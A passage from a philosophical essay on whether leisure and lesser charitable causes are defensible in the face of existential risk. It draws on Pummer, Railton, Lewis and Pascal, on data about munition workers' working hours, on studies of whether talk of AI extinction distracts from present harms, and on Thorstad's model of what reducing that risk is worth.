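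Suppose she gives the money to an orchestra instead. She might say that she loves the orchestra, so sending the money elsewhere would be a loss to her. Pummer accepts this kind of reason when a favourite charity does only slightly less good, but fifty operations are more than a slight difference. She might also say that nobody can rank great music against eyesight. Pummer allows that there may be no best charity, only an "upper set" of charities that are roughly equal or impossible to rank. Her claim is more convincing if her gift saves the orchestra from closing than if it buys new music stands. Perhaps her best defence is that the gift isn't really charity. If she is helping to keep open the hall where she hears concerts every month, the gift is more like buying a ticket and the comparison with music works, but then she can't also count the money as her help for people in need.

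The donor's duty is less clear when one of the charities works on existential risk. Pummer notes that people may have no duty to create happy lives, even when doing so would cost them nothing. He therefore allows a restricted principle that covers only failures to help existing people who aren't very well off. If only people alive now count, the donor's choice between bednets and AI safety depends on how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is. So A and B could agree on the conditional obligation and still disagree about which gift is wrong.

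Suppose a fifty-year-old malaria researcher could do more good by preventing pandemics, but only after retraining. She would spend five years on a student's income, start again among people half her age, and give up work she is good at. This would probably be a bigger sacrifice than A's.

Pummer's basic principle doesn't apply to the researcher, because the better option requires a greater sacrifice from her. He also considers stronger principles, on which you must do the much better thing even if it requires a slightly, moderately or much greater sacrifice, and finds them less plausible the stronger they get. He does think a slightly greater sacrifice is no excuse. If saving the hundred people from the train would mean losing your arm and also getting a mild sore throat, you still ought to save them rather than the one. But five years of retraining is a much greater sacrifice than a sore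 throat.

Christian Barry and Seth Lazar (2024), in *Supererogation and Optimisation*, examine a view called Symmetry. On this view, if you would have to make a certain sacrifice for a certain benefit when nothing else was at stake, you also have to make it on top of a sacrifice you are already making voluntarily. We can apply this to the researcher by comparing her with someone who does nothing for anyone and could produce the same extra benefit by spending five years in training. If he would have to do it, so would she. But if he could refuse, it would be strange to deny her the same choice just because she already fights malaria.

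The comparison with music therefore works for the researcher. If the stakes are high enough to override her permission to stay in her current work, they presumably override A's permission to play the cello too. The comparison wouldn't work for a graduate student who is equally drawn to malaria and pandemics and hasn't started work on either, because he is in much the same position as the donor.

In the last case, B has a personal reason for volunteering: he joined the hospital campaign after his father died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. Pummer counts losses to someone's projects, personal concerns and special relationships as costs, so B may lose something by switching even if pandemic work takes the same number of evenings. Pummer also mentions the idea that a friend's death in a drunk-driving accident could itself give you a reason to campaign against drunk driving,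 even if campaigning satisfies no desire of yours. So B has at least part of A's excuse.

But if any preference were enough of an excuse, the conditional obligation would hardly ever apply. McMahan discusses a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people, and says her fondness seems to exempt her from any duty to choose charities that help people. Pummer replies that she isn't exempt if giving to a much better charity would be only a slightly greater sacrifice. He suspects that even a moderate setback to someone's projects doesn't excuse doing much less good, though he is less sure about a moderate loss of well-being. On this view, B's bereavement would excuse him only if switching were a serious loss. It may well be if the campaign is how he grieves for his father, but not if he would be just as content working on pandemics after a month.

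B could also divide his time. Pummer points out that a donor's attachment may entitle her to give some of her donations to a favourite cause, but not all of them. Similarly, B might keep Tuesdays for the hospital and spend Thursdays on whatever helps most. According to Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Pummer also argues in his book *The Rules of Rescue* that many of us must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money on helping others, and that anyone who gives exactly 10 per cent must use it in the most cost-effective way. If so, B can't meet this minimum with the campaign alone unless it is the most cost-effective way for him to help.

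### Wrong, less good, or open to reproach

A can think B's campaign does less good than pandemic work without thinking it wrong. Even if she does think it wrong, she may have no right to reproach him. In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg distinguishes what ought to be the case from what people have a moral obligation to do. Perhaps more scientists ought to work on pandemics, in the sense that the world would be better if they did, but it doesn't follow that the malaria researcher has a duty to switch. Lichtenberg looks to institutions for change, and a university that paid scientists to retrain might achieve more than A could by scolding them.

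The guide-dog donor is a harder case. She did some good, and her neighbour who spent $1,000 on a television did none, yet on Pummer's view she acted wrongly and he may not have. Sinclair connects moral wrongs with blame, which involves reactions such as resentment and indignation. But it would be strange for the people she left blind to resent her and not her neighbour. Pummer separates judgements of acts from judgements of people when he discusses donors who stop giving for a bad reason, and the same distinction might help here. We could say that she made a wrong choice that her neighbour didn't make, without thinking worse of her than of him.

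Sinclair also thinks that whether someone has done the sort of wrong in the drowning-child case depends on whether he has engaged with the person in danger. In one of his examples, George dials a wrong number and is talking to Roman, a stranger in another state, when Roman starts to lose consciousness. George would wrong Roman by not calling an ambulance, although Roman is far away. But a cyclist who doesn't notice a child about to fall into a nearby river hasn't wronged the child in this way. If B has never thought about pandemics, he is more like the cyclist. Sinclair anticipates the reply that failing to engage can itself be wrong. A could also make B less like the cyclist by telling him about the danger, though hearing a statistic is very different from hearing a man collapse over the phone.

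Suppose B knows about the danger, would lose nothing by switching, and is wrong to stay with the hospital. If A accepts the conditional obligation, she can criticise him and still play the cello without being inconsistent. She would be saying that B must use his evenings well because he has given them up, while she may keep her Sundays. But it would be graceless of A to say this if she gives up nothing herself, and B could escape the criticism by staying at home and taking up the cello. If she has the evidence, A can still tell B, without reproaching him, that he would save more lives elsewhere.

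## Do leisure and lesser concerns take effort and attention away from the greater danger?

When B calls A inconsistent for playing the cello, he assumes she could have spent her Sunday preventing extinction. When A complains about the hospital campaign, she assumes the same about B's evenings. Time spent on one activity can't be spent on another, but that doesn't mean A would get an evening's worth of useful work done if she put the cello away, or that people worry less about extinction because they worry about hospitals.

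A might gain nothing by giving up her Sundays. She could watch television instead, much as C. S. Lewis warned wartime students that if they gave up good books they would only read bad ones. Or there may be nothing useful for her to do. Railton (1984) points out in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* that if a country has an adequate public system of disaster relief, people who drop everything to help will probably get in the way of the skilled relief workers. These excuses don't apply to everyone, so suppose that A is a pandemic researcher whose laboratory is open on Sundays. She could do more of her usual work, but she might be too tired to do it well.

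### Munition workers in 1916

When the First World War began, the British government suspended the limits on working hours in factories that made war materials. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and some worked more than 100. In 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up a committee on the health and fatigue of these workers, and its investigators recorded the workers' hours and output. Pencavel (2014) analysed these records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

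Most of his results come from figures that Horace Vernon, a physiologist, collected at a large factory in the Midlands. Over roughly a year, Vernon followed about 100 women who turned fuze bodies, 40 women who milled screw threads, 56 men on heavier work and 15 youths who bored caps. The data consist of 122 weekly observations of a group's average hours and output. Hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week because of holidays, illness, shortages of material and the army's changing demand for shells. The investigators took their figures from the factories' wage sheets, so the workers didn't know anyone would study them.

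Pencavel fitted a curve to these observations that could change shape at 49 hours, as long as the two parts met smoothly. He chose 49 because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, and because it fitted the data better than the other break points he tried. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours, so the 45th hour of the week produced as much as the 20th. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and after about 63 hours an extra hour added nothing. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Simpler curves peaked at 64 or 67 hours, and few observations lie beyond the peak, so Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly responds to extra hours once people work more than 60.

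Working on Sundays also reduced output. Workers with no day off produced about 10 per cent less in the same number of weekly hours. Pencavel estimated that someone who worked eight hours a day for six days produced slightly more than someone who worked ten hours a day for seven, despite working 22 fewer hours.

Ethel Osborne's records show no such bend. She collected figures on 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some weighing about 140 pounds. They worked between 25 and 63 hours a week, and their output was proportional to their hours. Pencavel points out that most of them worked less than 49 hours, so his other results would lead us to expect this. Osborne also recorded output hour by hour. It fell late in a shift but never to nothing, so shortening the working day would have reduced output if the number of working days had stayed the same.

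Pencavel concedes that readers used to thousands of data points may find this research "almost anecdotal". He also expects the point at which fatigue sets in to vary between jobs and people. In wartime, workers may have hidden tiredness that they would have shown in peacetime. The output figures also leave out people who were too ill to come in, and so may understate the harm of long hours.

If these results apply to A at all, her defence depends on how much she already works. If she works 60 hours a week, five more in the laboratory would add almost nothing to her output, and she may as well play the cello. But if she works 40 hours from Monday to Friday, another five would bring her to 45, which is still in the range where output is proportional to hours, so she would get an eighth more done. The penalty for Sunday work wouldn't apply either, because she would still have Saturday off.

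If she works seven hours a day from Monday to Saturday, a seventh day would raise her hours from 42 to 49, or by a sixth, but losing her only day of rest would reduce her output by about a tenth. Overall, she would produce roughly 5 per cent more. This is only a rough combination of Pencavel's results, but it suggests that most of the extra day would be wasted.

The factory records are evidence that A needs time away from work, but a woman who had Sunday off may have spent it sleeping or scrubbing floors. A would need separate evidence that playing the cello is a good way to spend that time.

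### Tiredness in other jobs

Making shells isn't much like research. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working hours and productivity*, studied something closer to office work, using daily records from a call centre. A central scheduler decided when the agents worked, so the researchers could compare each agent's shorter and longer days and weeks. On average, agents took longer over each call when they worked more hours. Most of them worked part-time, which suggests that in some jobs people may begin to slow down well before 49 hours. However, an agent who takes slightly longer over each call will usually still answer more calls in eight hours than in six.

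Tiredness may also carry over. In a follow-up on the munition workers, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) also looked at adjacent weeks. He hypothesized that a long week is more tiring and leaves less time to recover before the next one. If so, A can't judge the effect of working on Sunday just by what she gets done that day, because she may get less done on Wednesday as a result.

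Burnout takes longer to develop. *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing*, a study of public housing staff, uses a common model in which well-being at work depends on the balance between the demands on people and their resources, such as control over their work, support from colleagues and chances to recover. On this model, A could cope with more pressure if she had more time to recover, though more support from colleagues might help her just as much.

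Trials of shorter working weeks give the idea some support. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such trials, includes one from Iceland in which about 2,500 people in offices, schools and hospitals cut their week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 without losing pay. They reported less stress and better general health afterwards. According to the review, the Icelandic report doesn't mention adjusting for other factors, so something else may explain part of the improvement.

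People may also feel better without getting as much done. Supporters of the four-day week often claim both benefits, under what *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* calls the "100–80–100" model, in which workers keep all of their pay and all of their previous performance in 80 per cent of the hours. This is what employers hope for. If it were generally possible, a researcher on a five-day week could take a day off to learn an instrument and still get as much done. But a company could also meet the target by cutting pointless meetings, without anyone becoming less tired.

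### How much music does this excuse?

Railton describes a husband, Juan, whose friend asks why he does so much for his wife when he could be helping needier people. Part of Juan's answer is that people burn out if they try to save the world by themselves, and that those who keep going usually fit the work into a life that doesn't make them miserable. If A says the same about the cello, B's charge of inconsistency is much weaker. She plays on Sundays partly because she takes the danger seriously and wants to still be working on it in ten years.

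But this justifies playing music only while it adds more work than it displaces. Suppose playing for two hours a week refreshes A enough to get five extra hours' worth of work done, another two hours would add only one more hour's worth, and any more would add nothing. If she could be in the laboratory instead, only the first two hours are worth it. A keen amateur may play for ten hours a week, most of which would not be justified in this way. And if an hour's walk would refresh A as much as two hours of Bach, even the first two hours of playing are hard to justify on these grounds.

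The excuse also gets weaker when time is short. The wartime committee opposed Sunday work except for "quite short and isolated periods", when it could increase output. Suppose A does 100 units of work in a normal year. If she works Sundays, she does 110 units a year for two years, then burns out and does nothing in the third. Over three years she does 220 units instead of 300, but over the first eighteen months she does 165 instead of 150. So if she expects an engineered pandemic within eighteen months, she should work Sundays, even though she would burn out later.

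The sooner A expects a catastrophe, the harder it is for her to claim that she plays to help prevent it, and the stronger her selfish reason to play becomes. If she believes the danger is close and still says she plays to avoid burnout, B may reasonably suspect that she plays mainly for the selfish reason.

### Playing for the sake of the work

Railton discusses a worry about marriage similar to Wolf's worry about hobbies kept for their usefulness. When a friend praises John for how well he looks after his wife Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Railton thinks Anne could fairly feel hurt, because she may have hoped that John did it at least partly for her sake. The other members of A's string quartet might feel much the same if she told them that she plays with them because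 it makes her research go better on Mondays.

Railton's solution is to separate what makes an act right from what people think about when they act. In one of his examples, a tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and plays better. He would have given up this approach if it had made him play worse, but he no longer thinks about winning all the time.

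Railton thinks a consequentialist can be like this. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but doesn't calculate the effects of every choice and can do many things for their own sake. Such a person would live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. So A could play Bach because she loves Bach, as long as she would change her life if she learned that another one open to her would do more good.

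This doesn't make every Sunday with the cello right. In Railton's example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, although he knows that the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a village hit by drought. Railton holds that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan had a character that would make him stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. So it may be best for Juan to have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

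Similarly, A may do more good over thirty years if she loves music too much to miss a rehearsal, even if she should have been in the laboratory on some Sundays. B's premise that there is nothing wrong with playing would be false on those Sundays, but Railton treats whether to blame people for such failures as a separate question.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's solution fails. They think the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so the problem goes beyond the consequentialist's motives. On this view, Anne might be troubled to learn that John would leave her if he could do more good elsewhere, even if he never thought about doing so. The objection is less serious for A because her commitment is to the cello rather than to a person, though the other members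 of her quartet could still be hurt.

Railton also counts beauty and knowledge, along with happiness, as good in themselves. So an evening of Bach has some value on his view even if it does nothing for A's research. This avoids treating music as a kind of medicine, but A would then have to compare its value with that of the work she could have done instead, and we have seen that one evening of music is worth far less than even a small chance of preventing extinction.

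### When do worries compete?

Lesser concerns might draw public attention away from a greater danger. Alexander raised this possibility in his 2021 post after the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that people should worry about what AI is doing now instead of about superintelligence. Alexander's parallels included telling people to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, and about pneumonia instead of pandemic preparedness. He thought these two arguments were plausible in theory but that nobody would ever make them.

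Several of his readers replied that people do. One thought writers write far too much about nuclear war while real wars go on. Another remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of a new disease with only a few thousand cases. A reader in Britain said the later focus on Covid had also done harm, because people didn't get lumps checked and their cancer had spread by the time they saw a doctor.

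One reader suggested that the answer depends on who is worrying. The US Congress has very little time for debate, so time that senators spend on one bill is taken from others. Philosophy students talking late at night can worry about as many things as they like, and the general public is somewhere in between. Another reader thought worries compete only when one takes up a large share of everyone's attention, as a major political controversy does, and that long-term AI risk did not.

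A third idea was that advocates have only two or three chances in a generation to convince the public that something out of science fiction is a real and present danger. If so, campaigns about such dangers compete mainly with each other. A campaign for asteroid defence would then lose more support to a campaign about hostile aliens than to B's campaign about the hospital.

Suppose A and B both want to speak at an hour-long council meeting. If B's hospital campaign takes up forty minutes, A has only twenty left to talk about pandemics. The hospital then takes attention from the greater danger, whereas A's cello doesn't, unless the council is also discussing the orchestra's grant. So A can complain about the hospital for this reason without having to complain about music too. But most people who hear about the hospital aren't at the meeting, and we can't assume that hearing about it leaves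 them less attention for pandemics.

### A quarrel about status

Byrnes doesn't think the complaint about distraction is really about attention. Nobody would object to talk of police incompetence on the grounds that it distracts from police corruption. Newspapers don't limit themselves to one headline a month about the police, and if readers are interested in incompetence, editors will probably print more about corruption too. He thinks concern about extinction from AI and concern about its present harms could help each other in the same way. For example, both problems are harder to deal with because nobody can easily see how large AI models work.

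Byrnes's explanation is that two groups are competing for status. If governments act on extinction risk, they imply that the people who warned about it were right and their critics were wrong. The public will then trust the first group more on everything else, including bias and misinformation, which that group seems to care less about. Mostly the same people complain about police incompetence and police corruption, so neither complaint threatens the other. But it sounds quite natural to Byrnes when someone on the American left says that fighting drug cartels distracts from methadone clinics and reducing poverty, because those who want to send troops are usually political opponents of those who want to open clinics.

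This might also explain why people seldom accuse cellists of distracting the world from the risk of extinction. Cellists aren't a rival political camp, and their success doesn't reduce anyone's influence.

One reader objected that Byrnes hadn't imagined how the argument looks to someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd. Suppose you campaign against police corruption, and the newspapers fill up with claims that demons have possessed the police. If an interviewer asked you about the demons, you would naturally call them a distraction, and you would be right, whatever you thought of the people who believed in them. Byrnes replied that you would be more diplomatic if you saw the believers as allies. You might say they were right to be angry with the police and wrong only about the cause. The reader answered that sceptics have a reason not to see people who believe in AI extinction risk as allies,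 because they think those people's actions do more harm than good, for instance by helping to start OpenAI.

The objection seems right about many sceptics, who can call the attention a waste without caring about status. But then the real disagreement is about how likely extinction is, as Byrnes argued about the Munk Debate. The objection is also no defence for anyone who accepts that the danger is real and complains only about other people discussing it.

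Another reader doubted Byrnes's account of newspapers because reporters often have a set subject, so a technology reporter who writes about extinction may write less about other problems in technology. Byrnes answered that editors can reassign reporters, and that probably many more covered Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022 than before. Both could be right if a story displaces others on the same subject in the short term but leads editors to assign more reporters to that subject by the next year.

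### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the critics' complaint into a more formal shape and call it the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it allows AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
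2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect of extinction talk is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were executives in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products.

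Swoboda and colleagues find less evidence for the other two effects. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took the feature offline, which suggests that companies worry about present harms that could damage their brands. That year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

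They also question the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to spend their time removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. Overall, they conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported".

This seems a fair judgement of the critics' evidence, but it is weaker evidence that nobody is being distracted. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has stayed steady or grown, but it might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction, and we can't tell from the trend alone. Most of their examples also date from 2023 and 2024. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause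 in AI development. He isn't a neutral observer, though this doesn't make the argument any worse.

### Testing the public

To find out whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, we need to compare people who have heard about it with similar people who haven't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did this, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

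Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate problems, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

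The table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
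| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
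| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, at least on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the other differences should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check the earlier results, and the drop didn't reappear. Their figures for that experiment imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

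Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. A danger that people find less believable may not easily distract them from bias and job losses. The result could be different if most people came to think extinction was more likely than these immediate harms.

The participants also answered after reading five headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of news coverage. Someone can keep rating misinformation as a serious problem while a foundation moves its grants elsewhere or a parliament runs out of time for a bill to address it. These experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether present harms lost money or debating time, or how much.

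The experiments also test the reverse of A's claim that lesser causes draw attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi examined whether talk of extinction draws attention away from more immediate problems. To test A's claim, researchers would have to show people stories about hospital closures and measure whether they then cared less about pandemics or asteroids. They could test music by showing another group concert reviews, though an effect would be surprising.

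### A finite pool of worry

According to the idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", people worry less about one threat when they start to worry more about another. Covid-19 was a much more demanding test of this idea than five headlines, because it frightened almost everyone at once and went on for months. If the pool is small, people should have become less concerned about other dangers, such as climate change.

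Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern had fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied worry and attention separately during the pandemic. Attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but people who became more worried about Covid did not become less worried about the climate.

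People may go on caring about a danger that they have stopped reading or talking about, so B's hospital campaign could keep pandemics out of the local newspaper for a month without making anyone less afraid of them. A has little reason to mind this if she only needs the public to believe that pandemics are dangerous, but she has more reason if she needs readers to write to the council before Tuesday.

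## Must music and learning wait until the danger has passed?

A could also put the cello away until humanity is safe. She might reasonably agree to this if the wait would end next spring, but if it would last three hundred years, she would be giving up music for life.

C. S. Lewis considers a similar proposal in *Learning in War-Time* (Lewis, 1939), a sermon he gave to Oxford students in the first autumn of the Second World War. He asks how they can carry on with "placid occupations" while the lives of their friends and the liberties of Europe are in the balance, and whether this is like fiddling while Rome burns. He thinks they may carry on, though some of his arguments depend on his Christianity more than others.

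### On the edge of a precipice

Lewis starts by arguing that Christians, who believe that every person is heading for heaven or hell, should have asked long before the war how anyone can spend time on literature or biology. If culture is defensible in the face of damnation, he says, it is also defensible in the face of a war, which matters much less. He thinks someone who studies contentedly despite the risk of hell but stops for a European war is acting out of anxiety.

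This step relies on theology in two places. People who don't believe in hell have never had to defend their studies against it, and the defence that believers have doesn't carry over to the war. Lewis argues that Christians can offer ordinary work to God, whether they are sweeping floors or composing symphonies, so an hour of mathematics takes nothing away from God, though it still takes an hour away from the war. Similarly, A can play Bach to the glory of God, but her playing does nothing to prevent pandemics. Lewis accepts that war and religion leave room for culture for different reasons. He thinks war does so because it is finite and so can't absorb the whole attention of a human soul.

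His next argument does not depend on God. "Human life has always been lived on the edge of a precipice", he says, and if people had put off the search for knowledge and beauty until they were secure, they would never have begun. Even the nineteenth century was full of alarms. So a rule that culture must wait for safety would have ruled out all the culture there has ever been. This is a good reply to the general rule, but a weaker one to somebody who wants a pause until a particular danger ends, since a student in 1939 could have put off his degree until the war was over.

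Lewis also doubts that people can suspend culture at all. He warns that students who gave up good books would read bad ones instead. An atheist can accept this because it is a claim about psychology. It is a reason not to abolish culture, but someone who accepts it could still move one evening a week from Bach to pandemic research.

Lewis then says that people who live on a dangerous coast may have a duty to learn life-saving, and even to die saving a drowning man. But he thinks someone who thought and spoke of nothing else, and demanded that all other human activities stop until everyone could swim, would be a monomaniac. Someone who accepts the exclusivity claim is close to this. Lewis explains the mistake theologically, saying that people who give themselves entirely to a nation, party or class are giving Caesar what belongs to God. Without God, we would need another explanation, such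 as a limit on how much morality can require. The example also depends on drownings being occasional. A lifeguard who thinks of nothing else until nightfall isn't a monomaniac if a ferry is sinking offshore with two hundred people aboard.

Lewis allows for emergencies like this. He believes that taking part in the war is a duty, and that special circumstances can require people to give up some or all of their ordinary pursuits. He tells the students that if their country lets them stay at Oxford, this is some evidence that the learned life is their vocation for now. A can't take the same reassurance as easily, because no government has considered whether cellists should be required to work on preventing pandemics.

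Extinction would also take away one of Lewis's consolations. He tells students not to be too afraid of war because everyone dies eventually anyway, which is equally true of extinction. But he also suggests that the deeper significance of their work may become clear only to people who come after them. If a mathematician dies in a war, someone else can finish the proof, but after extinction nobody would be left to continue the work or see its significance.

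### An hour at cards

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal was also a Christian, but he had far less patience for pastimes. In the *Pensées*, the notes he left when he died, he imagines a man in a dungeon who doesn't know whether a court has sentenced him to death. The man has one hour to find out, which is also enough time to get any such sentence revoked. Pascal thinks it would be unnatural for him to spend that hour playing cards. Pascal writes about a precipice too, but his people run carelessly over it after putting something in front of them to block the view.

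Pascal objected to people who never ask whether the soul is immortal, more than to card-playing itself. He had only compassion for those who searched sincerely and remained in doubt. By this standard, A, who has read about pandemics and works on them during the week, is doing better than a neighbour who refuses to hear about them.

The prisoner should put down the cards, because an hour's effort can save his life and he can play afterwards. In another of Pascal's notes, condemned men in chains watch their companions die each day and wait for their turn. If they had a pack of cards, it would be cruel to tell them to put it away.

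Pascal wanted to extend the lesson from an hour to a lifetime. If we ought to give up eight days, he wrote, we ought to give up a hundred years. But the prisoner gives up almost nothing by leaving his cards for an hour, whereas someone who gives up a hundred years gives up their whole life. Pascal could answer that an eternal reward is worth any finite sacrifice, but A can't say this about preventing extinction, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

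John Adams, later the second US president, was an envoy in Paris during the American War of Independence. In *John Adams to Abigail Adams, 12 May 1780*, he tells his wife that he could fill volumes with descriptions of palaces, paintings and porcelain, but only by neglecting his duty. He says he must study politics and war so that his sons can study mathematics and philosophy. His sons must study those and subjects such as navigation, commerce and agriculture, so that their own children have a right to study painting, poetry and music.

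Besides the danger, he thinks a young country needs the useful arts more than the fine ones. He hasn't given up pleasure entirely. He has driven around Paris and admired its gardens and squares, but he can't spare the time to study the statues properly and describe them. A would be doing something similar if she played on Sundays but decided not to write a book about Bach.

Adams's plan takes two generations, so he is giving up his own study of the arts for his grandchildren rather than postponing it. The plan fails if his sons also have to study politics and war. Lewis could have used the family as an example, since Adams's eldest son, John Quincy, became a diplomat and then president, and John Quincy's son Charles Francis was the American minister in London during the Civil War.

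| | How long does the danger last? | Can their efforts end it? | Can they resume the pursuit later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's prisoner | An hour | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
| Pascal's men in chains | Until they die | No | No |
| Adams | The war, then a generation of building | He can help a lot | Only his grandchildren can |
| Lewis's students | The war, then other dangers | Each can help a little | Those who survive can |

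Suppose A is forty and expects to play until she is eighty. A six-year pause would take 15 per cent of her remaining years as a cellist, and a hundred-year pause would take all of them. The number of people who stop also matters. Others will keep the music going if A stops for sixty years, but if every cellist stopped for that long, hardly anyone would be left to teach the instrument.

### What one more century is worth

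Existential risk could be more like the prisoner's hour or more like Lewis's precipice. Thorstad examines what follows from each possibility in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting with a simple model. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

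v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for all later centuries, which comes to v ÷ r. Multiplying the two gives a gain of fv. If r is 20 per cent and f is 0.1, the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent and the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century.

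Because r cancels out, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether it starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, a tenth of it is a larger reduction, but the expected future is smaller. A cut of a fixed absolute size, however, is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Taking 0.1 percentage points off the risk is worth 0.5v if it starts at 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20 per cent.

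These gains are small only compared with Bostrom's figures. Suppose a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20 per cent, so that surviving this century is worth fifty billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000. That would save 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, half what it costs to save a life with bednets. So the priority claim could be true even on this model, but AI safety spending would do only twice as much good per dollar as bednets, not trillions of times as much. Thorstad himself accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at the margin.

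### A time of perils

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some limit what they may do and survive this "time of perils", and others perish. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has only recently gained the power to destroy itself, that the present situation is unsustainable, and that the next few centuries will determine whether humanity survives. Lewis thought people had always lived on a precipice, but he was speaking six years before the first atomic bomb.

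Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. But surviving is now worth 1,000v (v for this century plus 999v for later ones), so the gain is 20v, or 200 times the gain when the risk stayed at 20 per cent.

If the dangerous period lasts longer, humanity also has to survive the other dangerous centuries to benefit. With N dangerous centuries, and a safe future worth S, the gain is

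fv × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second part comes from the better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks by a fifth with each extra century of danger if r is 20 per cent. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk. Thorstad's table begins at two centuries, and the one-century column here uses the same formula.

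| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

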